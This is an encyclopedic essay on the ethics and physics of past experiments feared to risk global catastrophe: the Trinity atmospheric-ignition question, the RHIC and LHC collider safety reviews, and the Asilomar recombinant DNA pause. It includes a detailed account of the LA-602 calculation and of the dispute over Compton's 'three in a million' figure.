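# Moral precedents from past experiments that carried a feared risk of global catastrophe

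## Three decisions to proceed and the terms for judging them

Several times since 1945, scientists have gone ahead with an experiment after someone, often another scientist, suggested that it might cause a global catastrophe, meaning the death of everyone on Earth or harm approaching that scale. The best-known cases are the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945, the start-up of two particle colliders between 2000 and 2010, and the early work on joining genes from different organisms in the 1970s. None of the feared disasters happened. People still disagree about whether the scientists were right to proceed, and both critics and defenders of artificial intelligence (AI) now cite these decisions.

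### The cases

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, set off the first nuclear explosion, code-named Trinity, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had asked a small group at Berkeley whether the heat of such a bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy for the reaction to sustain itself and spread. Such a reaction, called atmospheric ignition, would have killed everyone, though physicists later showed that it is impossible on Earth. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who went on to head the laboratory's theoretical division, studied the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*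 (Horgan, 2015). The project's leaders went ahead. Because of wartime secrecy, no outsider reviewed the calculation, which Ord (2022) counts against them in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

Colliders drive two beams of particles into each other at close to the speed of light. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The much more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, first circulated beams in 2008 and had collided protons and lead nuclei by the end of 2010. People feared three outcomes. A collision might make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread outward at the speed of light. Or it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of "strange" quark matter that,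 if stable and negatively charged, might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact.

Alarm about RHIC broke out in the summer of 1999. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) suggests that it might have started with a magazine comment by the physicist Frank Wilczek, who had likened strangelets to a substance in a novel that freezes an ocean on contact. Wilczek and three other physicists then wrote the main safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), which found no reason to delay the machine. For the LHC, CERN's management asked for a review, which appeared in 2003, and later for a second. The second, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), found "no basis for any conceivable threat". Four of its five authors worked in CERN's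 own theory division. Both machines ran without causing a catastrophe.

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and usually then copy it inside bacteria. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine the genes of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with bacterial genes. He planned to put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed that step after another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object. In July 1974 Berg and a small committee asked scientists everywhere to hold off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and experiments that linked the DNA of animal viruses to other DNA able to copy itself. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, and agreed by a show of hands to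 resume under rules of containment, which used physical barriers or weakened host organisms to stop the altered microbes from escaping or surviving outside. A day later a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the scientists' statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. No epidemic followed. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), by a former director of the NIH, is the fullest short account.

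| Case | Date | Feared event | Figure offered | Who decided | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | July 1945 | Atmospheric ignition | None in the calculation; a magazine later attributed "three in a million" to Compton | Leaders of the Manhattan Project | People inside the project |
| RHIC | 2000 | Strangelet, black hole, collapse of the vacuum | Upper bounds; the main one from Dar and colleagues comes to 2 in 100 million over ten years | Brookhaven's management, with US government authorisation | The public, through published reviews and the press |
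| LHC | 2008–2010 | As for RHIC, with magnetic monopoles added | A verdict in words: no conceivable threat | CERN's management | The public, through published reviews and the press |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974–1975 | Epidemics from altered bacteria or viruses, perhaps spreading cancer | None | About 150 invited scientists, then the NIH | The public, through a press conference in 1974 and 16 reporters at Asilomar |

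These cases differ in kind, and a good deal of confused argument comes from treating them as one story told three times.

The Trinity physicists concluded that burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it. Three of the project's scientists wrote up the argument in 1946, after the test. Their abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, uses the word "likely", but the physicist Adrian Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found neither a risk figure in the report nor any result from which a reader could derive one. The famous figure comes from the writer Pearl Buck, who in 1959 reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculation had come out slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one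 in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe thought that Buck had misunderstood Compton completely.

For RHIC, by contrast, physicists did publish numerical upper bounds on the risk. They reasoned that similar collisions have long occurred in nature without visible disaster, and calculated how large the risk could be given that no one had observed one.

Nobody at Asilomar calculated a chance of human extinction. The biologists worried about a gut bacterium carrying a toxin or a tumour virus out of the laboratory, which could have been terrible without threatening the species. They could reduce that risk by moving a doubtful experiment into a sealed room, or by putting the foreign DNA into a bacterium too weak to survive outside the flask. The physicists at Trinity had no similar option, because they had to test the bomb in ordinary air.

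### Estimates, bounds and expected deaths

Risk estimates and risk bounds look alike on the page, but an estimate gives the probability of a catastrophe, while a bound gives only an upper limit on that probability.

Suppose engineers start 1,000 pumps of one design and two burst. They estimate that the next pump has about a 2 in 1,000 chance of bursting. They then start 1,000 pumps of another design, and none bursts. If each of these pumps had a 3 in 1,000 chance of bursting, all 1,000 would survive only about one time in twenty, so the engineers can say with fair confidence that the risk is below 3 in 1,000. That figure is a bound on the risk, and the true risk could be 1 in 1,000, one in a billion, or zero. The engineers can't tell which from this record.

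The collider figures are upper bounds of this sort. Dar and colleagues wrote that they were not estimating the risk; they deliberately chose weak constraints at each step to overstate the danger. Kent, their sharpest critic, agreed that everything in their analysis was consistent with a true risk of zero, and added that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. Anyone who cites "a 2 in 100 million risk" from RHIC is therefore mistaking an upper bound for an estimate. It is also a mistake to find a bound reassuring merely because the true risk may be far lower. To avoid this, Kent proposes asking whether one would still go ahead if the probability were known to equal the bound. If not, the case for safety has to rest at least partly on something else, such as a theoretical argument that the event cannot happen.

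Expected deaths are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 2,000 people gives 2 expected deaths, and a one in a million chance of killing 8 billion gives 8,000. The word "expected" is misleading because in the second example almost certainly nobody would die, and the death toll would never be 8,000. The multiplication puts a small chance of a huge loss on the same scale as a larger chance of a small one. If the probability is an upper bound, the result is too. Kent multiplied the RHIC bound by a world population of six billion and got no more than 120 expected deaths. This calculation counts only people now alive. Whether to include people who would never be born is a separate dispute, and including them changes the total enormously.

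Deciding when to stop requires not only this arithmetic but also a tolerable probability, the highest chance of catastrophe at which a person or body thinks it permissible to proceed. Setting one is a value judgement that physicists have mostly avoided making in public. In the revised version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues declined to say what upper limit would be acceptable and relied on physical arguments that they thought excluded the danger. Kent complained that nobody seemed ever to have examined the question seriously. Compton's limit of three in a million, if he said it, is the exception. It is an odd one because, in Buck's account, the calculated probability was almost equal to the limit.

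A further distinction is between probabilities that describe chance in nature and those that describe a person's uncertainty about a fact that is already fixed. The 1 in 6 chance of throwing a six with a fair die is of the first kind. For the second, suppose someone hands over a trick die that has a six either on every face or on none, and from what one knows of that person, one puts the probability of "every face" at 1 in 6. The chance of a six on a single throw is the same for both dice. Over ten throws, the fair die has about an 84 per cent chance of showing at least one six, but the trick die's chance is still 1 in 6, because the first throw reveals which kind of trick die it is.

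Atmospheric ignition was close to the trick die. Either a bomb of that size could set air burning or it couldn't, so "three in a million" could at most be a measure of how far someone doubted the calculation, not of how often such tests would end the world. Bethe went further and held, in a message that a colleague relayed to Kent, that the analysis allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, because no plausible explosion could reach the conditions for ignition. With strangelets, whether dangerous ones can exist is a fixed fact, but if they can, whether a particular collision makes one is a matter of chance. Recombinant DNA had more of the ordinary kind of risk, with many laboratories, many flasks and some rate of spills, but there was also ignorance about what the transplanted genes would do.

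### What makes a past decision a precedent

On the first afternoon at Asilomar, Harold Green, a Washington lawyer, told the biologists that their pause in research would serve as a moral precedent. He meant this as praise, and in Fredrickson's account he also called the pause a model of how science should handle such issues.

People may cite a precedent to justify a later act. For example, someone might argue that because physicists ran the Trinity test despite a feared catastrophe, others may run a comparable risk today. This argument holds only if the first decision was right, rather than just turning out well, and the later one resembles it in whatever respects made it right.

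A precedent may instead set a minimum standard. Brookhaven published a safety review before it switched on its collider, so one could argue that any laboratory now planning a frightening experiment owes the public at least that much. Someone can accept this argument and still think Brookhaven did too little.

A precedent can also serve as a warning. Someone who thinks a handful of men had no right to risk everyone's life on a secret calculation will cite Trinity as something never to repeat. The harmless outcome does not weaken that objection, just as arriving safely does not excuse driving drunk.

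People can use the same event in all these ways, sometimes in a single argument, and no authority like a court decides which use is correct. A moral precedent has force only through the demand for consistency, so anyone who approves of one act and condemns another must point to a difference between them. Differences are easy to find. Ord, who studies the bomb for possible lessons about AI and other new technologies, begins by listing some, including that the world was not on the brink of total war when he wrote and that the new technologies are not weapons. He compares the history to another traveller's account of a journey through a nearby land, which may warn of dangers even though it is not a map.

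Much therefore depends on which features of the old decisions mattered, and people disagree about this. Some trust a careful calculation by the best experts available, while others ask how often such experts have been wrong and who checked them. People who accept the same calculation may still disagree about what probability of catastrophe is tolerable, and whether any probability above zero is tolerable when everyone is at stake. They also disagree about how much danger an experiment's purpose could justify. Scientists on the Manhattan Project feared a German bomb, whereas the experiments colliding gold nuclei at Brookhaven could have waited a few years. Consent is also at issue, because in every case a small group took a risk, or what it believed might be one, on behalf of people it had not asked. Finally, some take the world's survival as proof that the scientists judged well, while others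 consider it no evidence at all, because nobody would be left to discuss a case that had gone the other way.

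## The case that the Trinity physicists had ruled out igniting the atmosphere

Between 1946 and 1991, Hans Bethe repeatedly answered the question of whether the first atomic bomb could have burned up the atmosphere. His bluntest reply, quoted by Inside Science, appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Bethe held that an atomic bomb cannot ignite the atmosphere and that the Trinity physicists knew this before the test. If he was right about both, Trinity is not a case of scientists accepting a small chance of ending the world. The first claim is now about as well established as anything in physics. The evidence for the second is weaker, and much of it is recollection, though the physics makes the claim easy to believe.

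Chance determines whether two particular nitrogen nuclei fuse when they meet, and Bethe was not denying this. But a fire in the air would involve something like 10³¹ nuclei, so many that the averages would determine whether it spread. As with the trick die, the only remaining uncertainty is about a fixed fact, here whether the physicists have the averages right.

### From Teller's question to a written report

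The Berkeley group met in July 1942 and, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), included Teller, Bethe and Emil Konopinski, who later did the detailed calculation. They had been discussing a second kind of bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion would start fusion in a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller's question about the air grew out of that plan.

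Oppenheimer took the train to Michigan, where Arthur Compton was on holiday by a lake. Accounts disagree about the year. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that he left from Berkeley in the summer of 1942, while Philip Ball writes in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that he left from Los Alamos in July 1943. The earlier date fits better with what Bethe told Horgan. Bethe said that he had checked the problem at once and that Oppenheimer accepted the answer on returning from the trip. He also described Compton as Oppenheimer's superior, which was true in 1942 but not a year later, when Oppenheimer was running Los Alamos under General Leslie Groves.

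Compton wrote in his memoirs that the two men thought further experiments were necessary. Bethe was less troubled, having found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. In a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus, he said "I didn't believe it from the first minute" and that he would not have bothered with the journey.

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski, and the two reportedly wrote a paper on it in 1943. That paper would be the best evidence of what the project knew before the test, but it is unpublished, and the public record contains only a reference to it. The calculation available today is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. It may well repeat the 1943 work, since Bethe remembered "one or two very good papers" by Konopinski and said that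 the matter was clear before the test. However, outsiders cannot check how much of the argument existed by then.

LA-602 stayed secret until the 1970s, but sources disagree about the year of its release. A copy of Wikipedia's *Effects of nuclear explosions* gives 1970, Nautilus gives 1973, and Wiescher and Langanke give 1979. The copy now in circulation is stamped "Verified unclassified". The dates may mark different steps, since a laboratory can verify a document's status years after declassifying it, but that is a guess, and the evidence does not settle which year is right. The year matters because a critic who demanded a recalculation in 1975 may not have been able to read the original.

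Shortly before the test, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe said that Fermi had never believed in the danger and was trying to relieve the tension, and that perhaps a few people took the bet. Time later reported that an unnamed "distinguished scientist" had offered a bet, at ten to one, that the air would ignite. Such odds don't show what anyone believed, because no one would have been left to pay or collect if the air had caught fire.

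### Gains and losses in burning air

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller reduced the question to comparing two rates: how fast fusion adds energy to a region of hot air, and how fast radiation removes it. If the gain from fusion is larger at some temperature, the region can heat itself and then its neighbours, and the fire may spread. If the loss to radiation is larger at every temperature, any fire goes out. The safety factor in LA-602 is the loss divided by the gain. Wherever they did not know a quantity, they deliberately exaggerated the danger.

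They took nitrogen as the fuel because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei are less tightly bound than those of oxygen or carbon. Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways. The physicists worried most about the reaction that produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus, and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). An ordinary chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts per molecule. They assumed that every fusion yielded the full 17.7 MeV. The nuclei can also merge completely, but this happens rarely and releases energy as gamma rays, which would escape the region without helping the fire spread.

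Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse with each other. This is expressed as a cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). The Trinity physicists calculated a target area of about 2 barns from the size of the nuclei and assumed that every hit caused a reaction.

That was generous to the fire, because nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other. Two nitrogen nuclei need between 8 and 9 MeV to get over this electrical barrier. Slower ones can only tunnel through it, a quantum effect that becomes extremely rare at low energies. The authors did the calculation once with the barrier in place and once as though it made no difference at all. In the second version, the average nitrogen nucleus gains energy at the rate

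gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV ≈ 0.42 √T MeV per microsecond,

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, the angle brackets denote an average over all the speeds present, and T is the temperature in MeV.

They also looked for other fuels. An explosion over the sea might add hydrogen to the air by throwing up clouds of steam, but the cross-section between hydrogen and nitrogen nuclei is only about 1 barn, too small to change the result. Experiments had already shown peak cross-sections of about an eighth of a barn for neutrons, which the nitrogen reactions also release.

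The air loses energy through its electrons. At these temperatures it is a mixture of bare nuclei and free electrons, and an electron gives off an X-ray whenever a nucleus deflects it. Physicists call this radiation bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Hot air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" allows for one effect that makes ignition easier. Nuclei pass energy to each other much more easily than to the lighter electrons, so the electrons stay cooler than the nuclei and radiate less.

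This half of the comparison had some experimental support during the war. Wiescher recounts in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* that physicists at the University of Notre Dame secretly ran an 8-million-volt accelerator for the project to study radiation processes, and that their results supported Compton's estimates of the energy loss.

The calculated energy losses exceeded the energy produced at every temperature, under both assumptions about the barrier. The ratio of losses to production was in the thousands at the lower temperatures, but it fell as the air got hotter and more nuclei cleared the barrier, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called this decline disquieting, and 1.6 is a thin margin for a calculation whose main input nobody had measured. However, their errors mostly understated the ratio, which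 would be higher if the true cross section were below 2 barns or the average yield below 17.7 MeV.

Real air near a bomb is not transparent. In *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of a standard handbook, Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan explain that the surrounding air absorbs the bomb's X-rays within a few feet. LA-602 addresses this in one sentence of its introduction, which says that a region that trapped its radiation would have to fill with radiation at the same temperature, and that this takes far more energy than nitrogen can supply. A short calculation shows the size of the shortfall. If all the nitrogen in a cubic metre of air fused at once and nothing escaped, it would release about 6 × 10¹³ joules. Because the energy of trapped radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, this would bring the cubic metre to only about 17 million degrees, far too cool for nitrogen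 to go on burning.

### The bomb that ignition would have needed

The safety factor falls to 1.6 at 10 MeV, which is about 116 billion degrees, since one electronvolt corresponds to about 11,600 degrees. Glasstone and Dolan put the hottest part of a fission explosion, the remains of the weapon, at several tens of millions of degrees. Bethe put the surrounding air at about one million degrees, and Wiescher and Langanke put it at a few million. The 10 MeV temperature is therefore more than a thousand times that of the exploding bomb and tens of thousands of times that of the air around it.

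A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air to 116 billion degrees. An alpha particle from the nitrogen reaction travels about 57 metres through air before giving up its energy, so it would escape from a smaller region into the cold air outside. The heated region would have to be a sphere of roughly that radius, containing about 775,000 cubic metres of air. The physicists estimated that heating it would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium if all the energy went into the air, and they thought that at most 1 per cent would. Trinity's yield of about 20 kilotons came from the fission of little more than one kilogram, which was too little by a factor of about a million if all the energy heated the air, and about 100 million if 1 per cent did.

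The paper also considers the reaction that Bethe remembered from Berkeley, in which two nitrogen nuclei turn into carbon and oxygen. These heavier fragments stop within about 7 metres, so a much smaller sphere would be enough. If the energy needed is scaled down with the volume, a bomb would have to fission about 3,000 kilograms of material even with no energy wasted, more than two thousand times as much as fissioned at Trinity. The reaction also releases less energy than the one that makes magnesium, which raises the safety factor.

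Fusion bombs worried the physicists more than fission bombs did. Burning deuterium loses less of its energy as radiation inside the bomb, so more might reach the air as heat. They calculated that a dangerous bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and argued that even such a bomb would fail because of an effect that Arthur Compton had discovered in the 1920s. An X-ray loses energy when it strikes a slow electron, but the electrons in very hot air move fast, and the X-ray usually gains energy from them. Most X-rays escape a small hot region before this can happen, but in a large one they hit electrons on the way out and carry off extra energy. The fire would therefore cool faster as it grew. They expected this effect to become important once the burning had advanced on the order of a hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

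Two separate barriers thus kept Trinity from igniting the atmosphere. The bomb could not heat enough air to the required temperature, and air at that temperature would have cooled anyway. The figure of 1.6, which critics often quote, applies only to the second barrier. If the cross section had been twice the assumed value, an impossibly large bomb might have started a reaction that energy loss through X-rays alone would not have stopped, but a 20-kiloton bomb would still have been about a million times too small.

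### Bethe's argument from the stars

Bethe (1946) published a shorter argument, *Can Air or Water Be Exploded?*, in March, five months before LA-602. He starts with the bomb's inert parts, including the firing mechanism and neutron reflector, which together weigh many times more than the nuclear explosive. Because the explosive has to heat these parts too, the air outside reaches only about a million degrees.

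Bethe used a figure of about 20 million degrees for the centres of ordinary stars, and fusion is slow even there. Hydrogen nuclei would take several million years to use up the Sun's carbon, a rate he estimated to be at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion. Nitrogen in air is a much worse fuel because the repulsion between two nuclei grows with the product of their charges, which is 6 for hydrogen and carbon but 49 for two nitrogen nuclei.

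Several scientists had written to ask him why the Sun keeps burning if air and water cannot. He replied that radiation escapes very slowly through the Sun's enormous bulk, whereas a small heated patch of air or water loses its heat almost at once. At 20 million degrees, the most favourable reactions he considered would release at least 10²⁶ times too little energy to replace what was lost. The safety factor of 1.6 is so much smaller because it applies to a temperature nearly 6,000 times higher.

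Bethe also answered the complaint that physicists were guessing beyond their data. He argued that laboratory experiments normally use higher energies than those in heated air. New phenomena may well appear at energies above anything tested, but he was extrapolating downwards, using standard quantum mechanics that measurements on light nuclei had always confirmed. The main source of error would be a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily, but he found that even the strongest possible resonance left the reaction many powers of ten short of ignition. He counted the stars only as supporting evidence, because astronomers infer the temperatures inside stars partly from theory.

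He concluded that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins". He expected the same of any conceivable improvement, but thought each new design would need its own detailed check before a test.

### What the physicists could claim in July 1945

Both documents date from after the test, so they show that the physicists were right, but not how sure they were on the day. Some of the physicists' statements soon after the war were less certain than Bethe's "simply impossible". Time reported that Bethe himself told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely".

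Teller's testimony is harder to reconcile with Bethe's account. On 31 October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of the proposed hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the earlier conclusions had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the new bomb and had a reason to make it look safe by comparison. Even so, he had worked on the calculation, he was writing less than four months after Trinity, and he did not describe the earlier risk as zero.

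LA-602's conclusion is also less confident than its abstract. LA-602 concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread is even less likely. But it analyses only a simple advancing front, and it concedes a "distant possibility that some other less simple mode of burning may maintain itself". It warns that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might be catastrophic worldwide through its shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks satisfactory experimental foundations.

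Wiescher and Langanke go further and write that ignition could not be deemed impossible before the test, because nobody had measured the cross sections. Those measurements mattered for a sphere of air at billions of degrees, and LA-602 allowed for their absence by assuming that every collision caused fusion. But a bomb of 20 kilotons cannot heat such a sphere to that temperature, because energy is conserved, so the missing measurements did not leave the Trinity bomb in doubt. The argument also did not need discoveries made after July 1945. George Gamow had worked out tunnelling in 1928, and he and Teller had used it to calculate reaction rates in stars in 1938.

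It is therefore entirely credible that Bethe and Konopinski had settled the problem by 1943. David Hawkins, the laboratory's historian, thought they had. In his volume of *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961; quoted in Nautilus), written in 1946 and 1947, he judged that "science and common sense" had assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere. Bethe told Horgan that during the test he never thought about burning the atmosphere and worried only about the initiator, a part he had helped to design. By Bethe's account, Compton never saw Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's better one, and went on worrying.

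### Later tests of the claim

In 1942 the Berkeley group thought that a fission bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium. Weapons designers soon learned that this was very difficult, even though deuterium nuclei carry a single charge each and fuse far more readily than nitrogen nuclei. If a fission bomb cannot easily ignite deuterium, there is little danger that it will ignite the nitrogen in the open air.

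LA-602 lacked a measurement of how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they collide. Alexander Zucker and his colleagues made that measurement at Oak Ridge National Laboratory by firing nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen, using a new cyclotron that began work in 1952. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the numbers. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than the 1946 calculation had assumed, so the true safety factor is higher than 1.6. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the Tsar Bomba, with a yield of 50 megatons, about 2,500 times that of Trinity, and the air did not ignite.

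In November 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He repeated the three-in-a-million figure attributed to Compton and asked for a new calculation on a modern computer. Bethe replied that ignition was simply impossible.

Officials in Washington asked the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, for its opinion. Its director, Roger Batzel, answered in December (Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on "The Ultimate Catastrophe"*). He declined to clear up what he saw as Dudley's confusion over "aether energy" and other matters. But he wrote, as quoted by Inside Science, that very conservative calculations had shown that neither air nor sea could sustain a fusion reaction, even after explosions of unrealistically high yield.

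Dudley accepted some of the criticism and shifted his argument to ordinary hydrogen in the oceans. The *Bulletin*'s editor closed the correspondence by pointing out that this reaction needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun. Dudley had the physics wrong, but it was reasonable to ask for a fresh calculation, and his article seems to have helped prompt one.

Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a more general analysis in *Physical Review A* in 1979. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had asked in LA-602 whether one kind of burning would sustain itself. Weaver and Wood asked what conditions any nuclear detonation would have to meet to travel indefinitely through a flat layer of gas or liquid. They considered detonations in which the matter is about as hot as the radiation passing through it and those in which it is much hotter, and they included the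 contribution of fusion chain reactions. They found that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a detonation under any circumstances. LA-602 had left open the possibility of a "less simple mode of burning", and their analysis closed much of that gap.

Weaver and Wood also calculated what it would take for an ocean to burn. It would need about twenty times as much deuterium as Earth's oceans contain, one part in 300 instead of one in 6,000, and a 20-million-megaton bomb would have to explode in it. They called that yield, 400,000 times that of the Tsar Bomba, "fantastic". No bomb of any size could ignite the nitrogen in the air.

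## The case that the Trinity test was a gamble nobody was entitled to take

Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear war plans, argued in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the Trinity scientists had gambled with everyone's life. He accepted that atmospheric ignition had turned out not to be a danger, but he considered the test a gamble because some of the scientists still saw a real chance of ignition beforehand.

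Critics like Ellsberg judge a decision by what the people who made it could justifiably believe at the time. Bethe's calculation gave him good reason to believe that the air would not burn. It is less clear that it gave the same assurance to everyone involved in the decision, or that the checking was good enough given the stakes.

### What people at the test believed

Ellsberg complained that nearly every account wrongly describes atmospheric ignition as ruled out before the first explosion. His strongest source was David Hawkins, the Los Alamos historian, who told him firmly that before Trinity, Hiroshima and Nagasaki nobody had confirmed by calculation that the chance was zero. In the same passage, reproduced in Future and Cosmos' *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018), Ellsberg adds that the experimentalists would have known that any such calculation could be wrong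 or leave something out.

Hawkins is a difficult witness for this case, though, because he also wrote, as a historian, that "science and common sense" had assured the impossibility of igniting the air, and he left open only a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth. The two statements are consistent if by "zero" he meant proof against every conceivable error. No calculation meets that standard, and a physicist who admits this may still think the chance too small to matter. Norris (2018), in *Daniel Ellsberg's Essential Truths About Our Nuclear Age*, reports Ellsberg's finding of "genuine uncertainty" without disputing it, but relays the word "negligible" for the chance itself.

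Ellsberg also relied on Enrico Fermi, who by Ellsberg's account never accepted Bethe's assurance. One of Ellsberg's sources quotes Fermi as saying before the test that ignition would take a miracle, and adding, "I reckon the chance of a miracle to be about ten percent." Ellsberg told The Real News Network that Fermi was taking bets at those odds. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, a ten percent chance would have meant 230 million expected deaths, and it is hard to believe that Fermi would have kept helping with the test if he had meant the figure seriously. The remark reads like a joke, and Bethe remembered the betting as a joke too.

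Bethe's recollections may be slanted too. Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* includes a comment from Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, who suspected that Bethe was sick of the question by the time Horgan interviewed him. Wellerstein thought Bethe was probably playing down both the effort that went into studying the question and the concerns that remained in 1945.

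There are signs that some people at the test worried about igniting the atmosphere. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators, had expected a brief flash. When the light lasted for seconds, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire, which people near him had joked about a few minutes earlier. According to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Fermi's bet disturbed some of the soldiers guarding the site so much that they asked to leave their posts, which infuriated Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist in charge of the test.

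Conant's thought lasted an instant, and the soldiers knew no nuclear physics. Of the people whose doubts are on record, only Teller had worked on the calculation. The others, including Compton, had to take it on trust.

### Compton's two rules

Compton's memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956) describes his reaction when Oppenheimer brought him the news by the lake. In a passage that Ord quotes, Compton wrote that burning the air or the ocean would be the ultimate catastrophe: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to ..." of ending mankind.

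The Nobel Prize-winning novelist Pearl Buck published almost the same sentence three years later. Her article, "The Bomb—The End of the World?", appeared on 8 March 1959 in the *American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Later in the article, she wrote that Compton would have halted the project if calculation had proved that the chances were higher than three in a million.

If it is better to live under the Nazis than to run a chance of ending mankind, then a chance of two in a million is too high, and so is one in a billion, but both are acceptable under the rule in Buck's article. The two rules also differ on the burden of proof. Someone who refuses to run any chance will stop until the physicists can show that the bomb is safe, while Compton, as Buck describes him, would stop only if they proved it too dangerous. An inconclusive calculation would therefore have let the work go on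 under Buck's version.

The conflict is less sharp if "a chance" means "an appreciable chance". Parents who say they would never risk a child's life still drive the child to school. Compton may have thought a chance became appreciable at roughly three in a million. But even on that reading, he was willing to accept some risk to everyone to defeat the Nazis, which the sentence about slavery seems to rule out.

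A three in a million chance of killing all 2.3 billion people then alive amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Horgan repeats a common misreport of the chance as one in three million, which would mean fewer than 800.

Seven thousand expected deaths is a small number compared with the toll of the war, in which the two bombs dropped on Japan alone killed at least 150,000 people. Someone who counted only expected deaths among the living, and thought the bomb would end the war even a few weeks sooner, could easily defend Compton's limit. A critic will answer that this count omits everyone who would never have been born, and that most of the people it includes had no part in the project. Buck's readers don't seem to have objected to the risk. Kent remarks that no controversy followed her article, and he would like to know what people today would think of the same risk in the same circumstances.

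### Whether Compton said it

Buck put the sentence about Nazi slavery in quotation marks but gave the figure in her own words. Philip Ball, in Nautilus, wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of her quotations match Compton's memoir nearly verbatim. She may have copied them, or Compton may have been repeating a story he had told many times, since Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer* records that he brought up the lakeside meeting in interviews and speeches. Five days before Buck's article appeared, he compared the arms race to a runaway reaction in an address at the National Book Awards.

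Kent infers from Compton's silence that he did give Buck the figure. Compton could easily have asked for a correction, and he surely would have wanted one if a magazine had wrongly described him as gambling with humanity. The inference is reasonable but not strong. Compton died in 1962, three years after the article, and if the article caused no controversy, he had no accusation to answer.

Bethe's explanation of the figure changed over time. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000, when Kent asked him about it through the physicist Kurt Gottfried, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". Bethe thus more or less conceded that Compton had said it.

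Whoever supplied the number, it can't have come directly from the physics, because the safety factor in LA-602 is a ratio, not a probability. To convert that ratio into a probability, somebody would have had to estimate how likely each input was to be wrong, and by how much, and there is no trace of anyone doing so.

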